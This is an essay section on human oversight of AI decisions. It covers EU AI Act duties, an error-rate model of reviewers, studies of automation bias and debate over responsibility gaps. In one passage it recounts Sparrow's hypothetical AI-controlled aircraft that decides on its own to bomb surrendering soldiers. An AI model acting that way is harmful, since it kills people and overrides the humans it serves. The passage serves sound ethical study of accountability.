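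Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words like "sufficient" vague in their conditions, because a factory robot and an admissions tool call for different kinds of knowledge and control. That is reasonable as theory, but a court would still have to decide what counts as sufficient.

### The conditions applied to a hiring tool

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a hiring tool as an example. Applicants record videos answering interview questions. The tool, trained on data from 1,000 earlier applicants, transcribes the answers and scores each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and this can lower their scores. A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite to an interview.

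The manager has the power to intervene, because they can ignore the score and assess the applicant independently. They have some of the understanding they need, because a warning tool tracks transcription errors and sound quality. Their self-control is more doubtful. Gaube and colleagues list the large number of applicants and the limited time to check them as a risk, and a tired manager may be unable to concentrate on the eightieth video even if they want to.

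The manager's intentions are the weakest point, because the manager is expected to fill the post quickly and reports to a group leader. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict, in which one person must invite only the best candidates and also correct unfairness. If that person can correct unfairness only by inviting people who look less suitable on paper, they have a good reason not to. Article 14 would not stop an employer from giving both tasks to the same manager.

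Even an ideal manager would miss some problems. Suppose the tool scores non-native speakers five points too low on average. A score of 61 instead of 66 won't look wrong in any single case. As with the bank's loan model, only someone who compares thousands of scores is likely to find the pattern.

Gaube and colleagues deal with this by dividing oversight into layers. In real-time oversight, someone, here the hiring manager, checks individual outputs. In systemic oversight, a technician follows the tool's performance across groups of applicants and can stop it. In compliance oversight, a compliance officer judges whether a reported problem is a fairness issue and can also stop the tool. People in every layer follow the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening, and they report problems to one another.

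The hiring example also shows how such a scheme can go wrong. The overseers are told to intervene according to their training, duties and discretion, so the scheme doesn't specify how many transcription errors should make the manager discard a score. The manager is also supposed to check for accents that might confuse the tool. This could protect an applicant, but it draws the manager's attention to something that has often led employers to discriminate.

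When Gaube and colleagues filled in their template for this case, they found that responsibility could become diffuse because each of the two formally designated overseers might rely on the other. The two-person check on biometric matches may have the same weakness. The researchers tried the template in four fields, including air traffic control and insulin delivery, and found gaps they might otherwise have overlooked. They didn't measure whether organisations that use it catch more errors.

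### Why compliance is hard to test

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two main ways an inspector could check human oversight at the hiring firm. One is a checklist, which covers whether someone has made the overseer aware of the tendency to trust AI outputs too much, whether the overseer has had adequate training on the system's limits, and whether there is a stop button. The firm could probably tick all three boxes after one afternoon's training, but a manager who has had the training may still accept every score the system gives.

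The alternative is to measure what overseers do. Researchers could watch them work for a set period and record whether they notice faulty outputs, step in when necessary and correct the ones that need it. This is much better evidence, but it requires experts in psychology or human-computer interaction, and a result from one setting may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often a firm should repeat the test, since software and staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by running an empirical test when a checklist doesn't give a clear answer.

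Measuring oversight also requires a pass mark, which the Act does not set. In a hypothetical case, the hiring tool misjudges 40 of 1,000 applicants. The manager corrects 30 of those errors but also overturns 5 per cent of the 960 correct scores, which adds 48 new errors. The total number of errors rises from 40 to 58.

Whether this oversight is effective depends on its purpose. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between detecting errors and the more demanding case where the human and the AI together do better than either would alone. The manager detects errors well but makes the overall result less accurate. However, they define effectiveness by how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The manager may therefore be worth having if the 48 new errors are mostly unnecessary interviews and the 30 corrections saved good candidates from rejection. A regulator would have to decide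 how many unnecessary interviews are acceptable to prevent one wrongful rejection.

Fairness errors are difficult even to count because fairness has several definitions. A system can't satisfy all of them at once, so testers may disagree about which scores are wrong. Langer and colleagues point out that vague standards cause two opposite problems. Firms, especially small ones, may avoid using AI because they can't be sure that they comply, and a firm that does use it can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one available.

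Technical standards are supposed to reduce this uncertainty. A developer that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to comply with the Act. The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the draft, lists its publication date as 7 August 2026 and the end of its public consultation as 7 October. Consultation on a separate international draft, which offers guidance on human oversight, ended in February 2026, according to DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025).

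The European draft standard may not set a numerical pass mark either. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* says the draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, and is not specific to any sector. One pass mark is unlikely to suit both a hiring tool and a system that reads brain scans. Even if the standard did set one, it wouldn't bind the courts. Sterz and colleagues warn that judges in a dispute would still have to examine whether the oversight was effective, and that standards based on such a vague article might not survive that examination.

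### The timetable, and what is left to contracts

The EU postponed the high-risk duties partly because the standards were delayed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, also cites the slow creation of national authorities and assessment procedures. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), the duties for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit, education and law enforcement apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* confirms that the same two dates apply to the deployer's duties.

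A developer that lawfully puts a model of its hiring tool on the market before the December 2027 deadline can keep selling that model without the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Developers therefore have a reason to release products before the deadline and to be careful about altering them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

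The EU also softened a duty that already applies. Developers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to help staff build that knowledge. Until the high-risk duties begin, this is the closest the AI Act comes to a general requirement to train overseers.

Until then, an employer that wants a tool it can oversee has to negotiate for it. The contract could require the developer to disclose known weaknesses, provide logs and an override function, and give notice before changing the model. It could also let the employer plant wrong scores to see whether staff notice them. A large bank may be able to insist on these terms, but a small firm with a standard subscription probably can't.

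Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that until late 2027 only contracts can settle whether human backup is real, if anything can. Regulators can see that a company assigned and trained someone, but they can't easily see whether that person could overrule the system when it matters. A seller could show that its human backup works by promising to pay when the service fails, since a seller without real backup would expect to pay more often.

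The promised sum has to be large enough to cover failures the buyer can't prove. If a failure costs the buyer €100,000 and the buyer can prove only half of such failures, the seller has to promise €200,000 for the buyer to break even on average. A promise that exceeds what the seller could pay isn't credible, and a court may refuse to enforce one that far exceeds the actual loss. English courts can uphold such a sum if it isn't out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the buyer. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised maintaining human backup as a legitimate interest.

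A contract also protects only the people who sign it. An applicant whom the hiring tool wrongly scores at 61 isn't a party to the contract between the employer and the developer and will probably never see its terms.

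## How well people catch an AI system's mistakes

An overseer who can overrule an AI system improves its decisions only if they notice its errors and leave its correct outputs alone. Laws and training courses focus on noticing errors, but a short calculation shows that leaving correct outputs alone often matters more.

### When review reduces errors

Suppose the bank's software gives the wrong answer for a share *e* of loan applications. An employee reviews every recommendation, catches a share *c* of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturns a share *f* of the right ones. Since the decision is yes or no, overturning a wrong answer always produces the right one, and overturning a right answer always produces a wrong one. The final error rate is

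*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

where *e*(1 − *c*) is the errors the employee misses and (1 − *e*)*f* is the errors the employee adds. Review therefore reduces errors only if

*c*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

If software makes recommendations on 10,000 applications and is wrong 5 per cent of the time, it makes 500 errors. An employee who catches 40 per cent of them corrects 200. If the same employee also overturns 5 per cent of the 9,500 correct recommendations, that adds 475 new errors. The employee's review therefore raises the total from 500 to 775, and the error rate from 5 per cent to 7.75 per cent.

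To break even, the employee would have to be 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one, but this employee is only 8 times as likely. The required ratio rises as the software becomes more accurate.

| System's error rate (*e*) | *c*/*f* needed to break even | Highest *f* an overseer can afford if *c* is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.4% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 20% | 4 | 10% |
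| 50% | 1 | 40% |

The hypothetical hiring manager fits this pattern, correcting 30 of the tool's 40 errors but still making the results worse. The manager was 15 times as likely to overturn a wrong score as a right one, but that ratio had to exceed 24 for the changes to improve the results.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but people rarely see them that way. If a missed error does harm *M* and a wrong reversal does harm *R*, the employee's ratio has to exceed (1 − *e*)/*e* multiplied by *R*/*M*. Suppose the employee reviews only refusals, 5 per cent of which are wrong. A missed error means refusing someone who would have repaid, and a wrong reversal means lending to someone who won't. If a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a bad loan, the required ratio falls from 19 to about 6.3, and the review does more good than harm. But a bank may lose ten times as much on a bad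 loan as it earns on a good one. If it counts only its own money, the required ratio is 190, and the employee should let every refusal stand without reading it. The bank and its regulator could therefore agree on how well the employee performs and still disagree about whether the review works.

Checking also takes time. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), checking every line of a short financial brief takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours, so a full check saves time on average only if the error rate is above 4.5 per cent (27/600). The reviewer in the paper's test was an AI model, so the results are not direct evidence about people. The model checked more as the stated error rate rose, but not in the way the theory predicted.

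Overseers can't rely on being more suspicious, because suspicion raises both *c* and *f*. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured both in *EduPanel*. Twelve people with teaching experience watched teaching videos and checked scores that an AI system had given them. The researchers had secretly replaced some of the scores with ones that were wrong by at least two points on a five-point scale. The participants caught 44 per cent of the 26 valid planted errors and wrongly rejected 10 per cent of the 80 correct scores. When the researchers compared planted errors with correct scores, the participants' agreement ratings favoured the correct score about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

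In that experiment, a ratio of 4.4 was high enough for the reviewers' judgements to reduce errors, because about a quarter of the AI's scores were wrong. If only 5 per cent had been wrong, acting on the same judgements would have raised the error rate to about 12 per cent. The experts had also heard beforehand that "the assistant can be wrong", whereas a bank employee may not have heard such a warning since a training session two years earlier. The study used only 12 videos, but few others measure both numbers.

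### Why people miss errors

Automation bias is the best-documented reason people miss an AI system's mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, the least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

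The researchers made up the suggestions, and a hospital would be unlikely to buy a tool that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, so the size of the drop doesn't apply to ordinary practice. But the bad suggestions misled even radiologists with long experience.

Another cause is that people can't watch closely for something that rarely happens. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about industrial plants and aircraft in her 1983 essay "Ironies of Automation". She cited research showing that even a motivated person can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. She found it ironic that designers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly.

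Better software can make human oversight worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. In the error model, improving the software lowers *e*, which raises the ratio the overseer has to reach, and it may also lower *c*.

Bainbridge also argued that operators lose their skills when they stop using them. A bank employee who has only ever confirmed the software's recommendations may not recognize a doubtful payslip that someone who assessed loans by hand for ten years would spot. The software also tends to fail on the unusual cases that need the most skill.

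Workload also affects whether people correct mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions marked as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. An employee with forty files an hour has a similar problem, because approving a decision takes one click, while overturning it takes an investigation and perhaps a note to a manager. The manager's reaction adds pressure, because an employee who wrongly overturns the software's decision can't blame the software, as one who wrongly approves it can.

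*From Process to Evidence* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error in legal documents drafted by AI. A lawyer can find an invented court case by looking it up. But if the draft leaves out a binding precedent, nothing on the page shows that it is missing, so the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research.

People also miss many errors when no machine is involved. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that, in controlled trials of scientific peer review, reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors that researchers had planted in a manuscript, and training helped little. A *c* of 40 per cent is therefore not a pessimistic assumption.

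### People with AI, people alone and AI alone

Whether an overseer helps also depends on the alternative. A bank deciding whether to buy the software should compare its employees using the software with its employees working alone, while a bank deciding whether to drop the review should compare its employees using the software with the software alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. They expressed the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores in units of standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Compared with the better of the two, the combination did worse when the AI was better than the person (−0.54) and improved on it when the person was better than the AI (+0.46).

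In one of these experiments, an AI system detected fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy, people alone reached 55 per cent, and people with the AI's advice reached 69 per cent. In the same experiment, the AI identified birds in photographs with 73 per cent accuracy, but people alone reached 81 per cent and people with the AI reached 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI over themselves.

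These studies mostly predate current models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023, which gave some reason to think the problem was fading. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analyzed 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and again did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

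Medicine shows the same pattern. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial from the GPT-4 era, tested 50 physicians on written cases with or without access to the model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, and the model alone scored 16 points above the physicians who didn't have it. Later trials gave physicians a more structured way to use the AI. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians did better with an AI's first or second opinion than with conventional resources, but they didn't clearly beat the AI alone.

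*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with 5,264 readings in which pathologists could see the AI's diagnosis. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, or 2.3 per cent. In 477 readings a pathologist who had been wrong without the AI was right with it, and in 4,327 a pathologist confirmed a correct diagnosis. The pathologist was wrong in the remaining 460. In at least 340 readings, then, the AI was right and the pathologist didn't follow it. The AI made the pathologists more accurate, but accepting its diagnosis every time would have produced even fewer errors.

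Training can make people less likely to follow an AI system's incorrect advice without making them more willing to follow its correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the United States Army's officer academy, with the general public. Automation bias, defined as following incorrect advice, occurred at a rate of 3.9 per cent among the cadets and 9.0 per cent among the public. But the cadets were no less reluctant than the public to follow correct advice.

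### Two experiments on oversight itself

Most of these studies measure whether AI helps people. Two European experiments are closer to what lawmakers have in mind, because they tested what an overseer adds to a system's recommendation.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American pupils had done in a national maths test. Participants saw a short profile of each pupil and chose whether to receive an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers made the two sources equally accurate and told the participants so. They randomly assigned 108 participants to accept the estimate unchanged, while the other 184 could change it.

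Participants chose the model 66 per cent of the time when they couldn't change its estimate, and 7 percentage points more often when they could. They were also more confident in the predictions they had been able to adjust. But those predictions were slightly worse, missing the true result by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for the predictions they couldn't adjust.

These overseers changed 63 per cent of the estimates, but they were slightly less likely to change the worst ones. They adjusted 60 per cent of the estimates that were off by 26 percentiles or more, compared with 64 per cent of the better ones, and made smaller adjustments to the bad estimates. A likely reason is that the participants used the same profile as the model, so a profile that made a weak pupil look strong misled both. The experiment, run in 2021, used students instead of experts and gave them no feedback,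 and the loss in accuracy was small. An overseer who had met the pupils might have done much better.

The European Commission's research centre tested whether human oversight protects against discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. Some worked alone, while others had either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which type they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

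The professionals followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often. Without AI, they tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The fair AI didn't remove the bias over nationality. Participants' own preferences affected their choices about as much with AI as without it.

Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. A discriminatory system can therefore shift the overall pattern of decisions even if overseers often disagree with it. Participants also had a motive to follow the generic AI, because it predicted performance more accurately and they earned more when their chosen applicants performed well. Real recruiters and lenders often have the same motive. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people saw their role as representing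 their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines.

### Green's argument against oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of algorithms in government, examined 41 such policies and found two flaws. The policies rely on people to oversee algorithms, but the evidence suggests that people mostly can't do this. Relying on human oversight also makes flawed tools look acceptable, because an agency that would struggle to defend an inaccurate risk score can point to the official who makes the final decision. The public gets a false sense of security, and the agency and the company that sold the tool avoid answering for its flaws.

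Green's claim about what people can do has held up well since 2022 for tasks where the software is more accurate than the overseer. His claim about legitimacy is harder to test, but Sele and Chugunova's results fit it. Letting people adjust the model's estimates made them more willing to use it and more confident in the results, but it also made the results less accurate. Participants also thought people should almost always monitor algorithms that make important decisions.

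Green proposes institutional oversight rather than full automation. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public could then review that case before the agency adopted the tool. If the agency couldn't show that its officials catch errors, it couldn't use their presence as a reason to adopt the tool.

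One criticism of Green's argument is that it considers overseers mainly as a safeguard against bad outputs. An official who hears a claimant's objection or explains a refusal may be worth having even if decisions become somewhat less accurate. Green could accept this if the agency says openly that the official is there for that purpose and doesn't count them as protection against errors.

A stronger objection is that some systems are so bad that almost any reviewer helps. In Michigan's unemployment system, for example, 93 per cent of the fraud accusations that no person reviewed were wrong. At that rate, a reviewer could reduce errors even while overturning a larger share of the correct accusations than of the wrong ones. But nearly half of the accusations were still wrong when a person took part, and Green would say that the agency should never have used the system.

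### Making review work

Review helps most when the person has information that the system lacks. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes X-ray experiments that a scientist ran with a team of AI agents. The scientist caught only 12, 12 and 26 per cent of the agents' errors in three experiments, but some of those catches came from looking at the physical results. In one case the scientist noticed that the measurements were 0.05 millimetres apart although the settings allowed steps of 0.01, and an agent then fixed the fault in the code. Similarly, a bank could have an employee phone self-employed applicants about their accounts instead of rereading the figures that the software has already used.

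In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants with the help of a supposed AI system that was sometimes wrong. Its errors did more harm when participants saw its output before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards. An employee who records a view before seeing the system's output is also harder to dismiss as someone who merely approves it, though this takes more time for each file.

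Feedback may matter even more. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included feedback on whether participants' answers were right. Explanations of the AI's output were associated with a loss when participants got no feedback (*g* = −0.31) and a gain when they did (*g* = 0.30). The gain is uncertain because its range of plausible values includes zero, and no experiment had deliberately varied feedback. But it's reasonable to doubt that people can learn when to trust a system if nobody tells them when it was wrong.

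Lenders have trouble giving this feedback to employees who review an AI system's refusals. The bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if the employee overturns the refusal, so the employee never learns which refusals were wrongly confirmed, and these are the errors that matter most to applicants. The bank could provide the feedback by lending to a small random sample of the people it would have refused, which would cost it money, or by including test files whose correct answer it already knows.

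The error model also suggests sending people only the cases that are likely to be wrong. Suppose a second check flags 600 of the bank's 10,000 files, and 300 of those are among the 500 that the software got wrong. Half of the flagged files are errors, so the required ratio is 1 instead of 19. The employee from the first example, who catches 40 per cent of errors and overturns 5 per cent of correct answers, now corrects 120 errors and adds 15. The total number of errors falls from 500 to 395 instead of rising to 775. Reviewing all 10,000 files at forty an hour would take 250 hours. In the same time, the employee could spend 25 minutes on each flagged file, and would probably catch more errors.

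*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a scheme like this for SNAP, the American food assistance programme. An AI flags benefit cases for staff to check, and 80 per cent of its flags are real errors. Combining flagged cases with ordinary review brought more jurisdictions to the target error rate than reviewing flagged cases alone, because ordinary review also finds errors the AI can't detect. With the combined method, 24 jurisdictions reached the target if staff corrected 60 per cent of the flagged errors, and 27 did if staff corrected all of them. The simulation's main assumption is that staff correct 80 per cent, far above the 44 per cent that Dong and colleagues' experts caught, although a flag makes an error easier to find.

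Flagging also has drawbacks. A system can leave a case to a person by withholding its output when it is unsure, which researchers call selective prediction. According to *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), this limits the harm from automation bias overall but leads people to miss more cases that need attention. A bank also can't make flagging reliable just by adding more AI checkers, because models trained on similar data make similar mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes.

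Flagging is also hard to reconcile with data protection law. The bank's other 9,400 decisions would count as solely automated, even if the bank made fewer errors overall than one whose employees reviewed every file.

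## Moral responsibility when a person approves a machine's decision

Suppose a bank employee confirms the software's refusal of a loan and the refusal turns out to be wrong. Philosophers have traditionally set two conditions for blaming someone in that position. The person must have had control, meaning they could have acted differently and that would have changed the outcome, and they must have understood what they were doing, or be someone who should have. In *The responsibility gap*, which gave the debate about AI and responsibility its name, Matthias (2004) combines these conditions, holding that people are responsible only if they know the particular facts surrounding their action and can freely choose from a suitable set of alternatives.

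Whether someone who clicks "approve" meets these conditions depends on the details. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla work at the bank and each approves a wrong refusal. Anna notices a payslip that contradicts the income on the screen, but approves anyway because overturning the refusal would mean writing to her manager. She had control and knowledge, so she is to blame. Ben reads the file carefully, but nobody has told him that the software has a flaw in how it treats self-employed people. He could have rejected the recommendation but had no reason to. Carla approves the refusal without opening the file.

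Carla's case is the hardest. Not knowing something doesn't usually excuse people who could easily have checked it. But if Carla has forty files an hour and a proper check takes ten minutes, she can't check them all, and much of the blame belongs to the manager who set the target. She still decides whether to sign for checks she hasn't made, so it is fair to blame her a little for signing, though less if she would lose her job for refusing.

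### The argument that nobody is responsible

Some philosophers think autonomous systems cause harms for which it would be unfair to hold any human responsible. They call this a responsibility gap.

Matthias starts with how people divide responsibility for ordinary objects. If someone burns down their house while using a candle in the normal way, they are responsible, because everyone knows what a candle does. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could expect that. A product's instructions in effect transfer control from the maker to the user by describing how the product will behave.

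A machine that learns while in use breaks this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower adapt to the building's traffic. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The building's owner didn't choose this, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it, because the lifts had changed their own settings since leaving the factory. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will be short in the long run, but not that they will be short on a particular day. The mistake isn't a defect in the usual sense either, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors to improve.

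Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applied similar reasoning to weapons. In his example, an aircraft controlled by an AI system deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. The system has not malfunctioned. Prosecutors would charge a human pilot who did the same thing with a war crime.

Sparrow considers who could be charged when an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong targets. The programmers may have warned the buyer that this could happen, and if the weapon learns from experience, its choices may differ from what they intended. Sparrow thinks blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer is a better candidate, because officers who fire artillery also accept the risk that some shells will land off target. But if the weapon really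 chooses its own targets, the officer would take the blame for choices they didn't make. Sparrow argues that holding the machine itself responsible only makes sense if people could punish it, which would require it to suffer in a way that others could take seriously.

The full argument has five steps:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over it and enough knowledge to foresee it.
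2. Nobody who builds, buys or uses a learning machine has that control and knowledge over its particular actions.
3. The machine can't be responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harms that it causes.
5. Somebody ought to be.

Matthias thought that society couldn't do without learning machines and would have to find some way to deal with the responsibility gap they create. Sparrow concluded that using autonomous weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death. In his view, an army that deploys these weapons is unfair either to the people the weapons kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

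### Objections to the gap

The most common objection is to the claim that nobody has enough control. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon to patrol a region doesn't control which targets it hits, but does control whether to send it, and therefore whether to impose the risk. In the same way, a bank that lets software decide its loan applications, knowing how often the software is wrong, has accepted those errors in advance, even though it doesn't know which applicants they will affect. The Dutch think tank HCSS (2025) published a similar view, that the unpredictability of autonomous weapons doesn't rule out moral responsibility, even if it leaves a legal gap.

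Sparrow anticipated this objection with his artillery comparison. He replies that armies buy smart weapons because they choose targets well, so it is odd to treat their choices as mere inaccuracy, like the scatter of shells. This reply is the weakest part of his argument. He says that an autonomous weapon "could" attack the wrong target in some special sense, but admits that this sense must remain "somewhat mysterious". Whatever the sense is, the officer still knew that the weapon might attack the wrong target.

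The objection has a limit, though, because a bank that tested the software properly and found that it made fewer mistakes than its staff may be responsible for taking the risk without having done anything blameworthy. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, accept that result. They argue that there are no responsibility gaps, because a harm that a machine causes is either blameless or the indirect fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They focus on whether the machine's level of risk was morally acceptable. For an applicant, the question is then whether the bank should have been using the software at all, which a regulator can investigate before anybody suffers harm.

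People can also share responsibility. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter that argues AI doesn't necessarily create a responsibility gap, distinguishes such gaps from what philosophers call the problem of many hands. Its example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Belgium in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else hadn't checked them, and the designers had built an unstable ship. It's hard to say how much blame each person deserves, but it would be absurd to say that nobody deserves any. Ben's wrong refusal probably has a similar history, in which a developer didn't mention the flaw and a manager didn't ask.

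Armies already have a system for dividing responsibility among many people. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command can settle who is responsible for an autonomous weapon. A related idea is to treat the weapon as the commander's subordinate. Spadaro, in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, objects that the law on superiors' responsibility concerns relations between people, and that controlling a soldier differs from controlling a weapon.

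Another proposal is for someone to accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, call this "blank check" responsibility and think a person of sufficiently high standing could accept it for a robot's actions. A minister who volunteers for this has something to lose and has power over whether the robot goes to war, whereas a junior bank employee who accepts responsibility as a condition of the job has little power or choice. The proposal therefore offers little support for rules that make an overseer responsible.

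Other philosophers think that ordinary moral practice can already handle these cases. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Tigard argues that the process of holding people responsible is flexible enough to accommodate new technology. Besides blaming and punishing one another, people ask for explanations, and someone can owe an explanation without being at fault. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), Baum, Kiener and colleagues develop this idea into "strict moral answerability", the view that someone who sets a system to work must answer for what it does, even if they were not careless, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions.

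On this view, Ben may owe the applicant an account of what he checked, and the bank owes a much fuller one, because it could have tested the software on self-employed applicants before using it. This meets part of Sparrow's demand, since he thinks the relatives of someone killed in war are entitled to know who is responsible and what their reasons were. It doesn't meet his demand for a person who could fairly be punished for a war crime.

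A few philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but doubt that they matter. According to Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Peter Königs holds that autonomous robots create gaps that need not be a problem. Champagne replies that this makes no sense, because calling something a responsibility gap already implies that something is missing. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* goes further than Königs and argues that some gaps are welcome, since they can spare people the burden of choices in which every option is wrong. That might comfort a doctor who has to choose between two patients for one bed, but nobody benefits when a wrong loan refusal goes unexplained.

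### What remains of the argument with a person in the loop

If a person must approve every decision, someone has control. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) formalizes this point. A decision procedure has a responsibility gap when something goes wrong and no participant is counterfactually responsible, roughly meaning that none of them could have prevented it. An overseer with a working "reject" button could have prevented the decision, so the procedure has no gap.

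That test is very easy to pass because, in this simple form, it ignores knowledge. Ben could have prevented the wrong refusal by clicking the other button, but he had no way of knowing that he should. So it can be true that nobody knew enough even when someone had control.

In a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias considered having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He dismissed this "trivial solution" because the software was for places without experts, and because nobody would need the machine if every machine could have an expert. The second reason is wrong, since banks and hospitals often use both. Paying an expert to review a machine's answer costs less than paying one to work it out. But it costs less because the expert spends less time on each case, and so knows less about it than someone who decided it from scratch.

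Sparrow thought that human approval would avoid the problem of assigning responsibility in the short to medium term, until battle became too fast for people. He also saw that approval can hide the problem. In his example, a fighter pilot relies on a computer to label objects on a screen as friend or foe. If the pilot fires because of a wrong label, the pilot made the final decision, but the decision that mattered was the computer's earlier labelling.

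*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which examines teams of people and robot swarms in emergencies, distinguishes several kinds of responsibility gap. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the decision, or nobody with enough awareness, ability and motivation to prevent the harm. Requiring a person to sign off on the decision provides someone to blame. But if that person can't explain the machine's output or spot a bad one, the signature doesn't help explain the decision or prevent the harm, and it may draw blame away from people who could have done so. The paper warns that human-in-the-loop requirements may shift responsibility from designers and institutions to frontline staff.

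### The moral crumple zone and the Uber crash

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, while a moral crumple zone protects the system. Chiodo and colleagues note that this can allow a faulty AI system to stay in use. Elish's cases included the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, where public attention focused more on the operators and pilots than on the design of the machines they were using.

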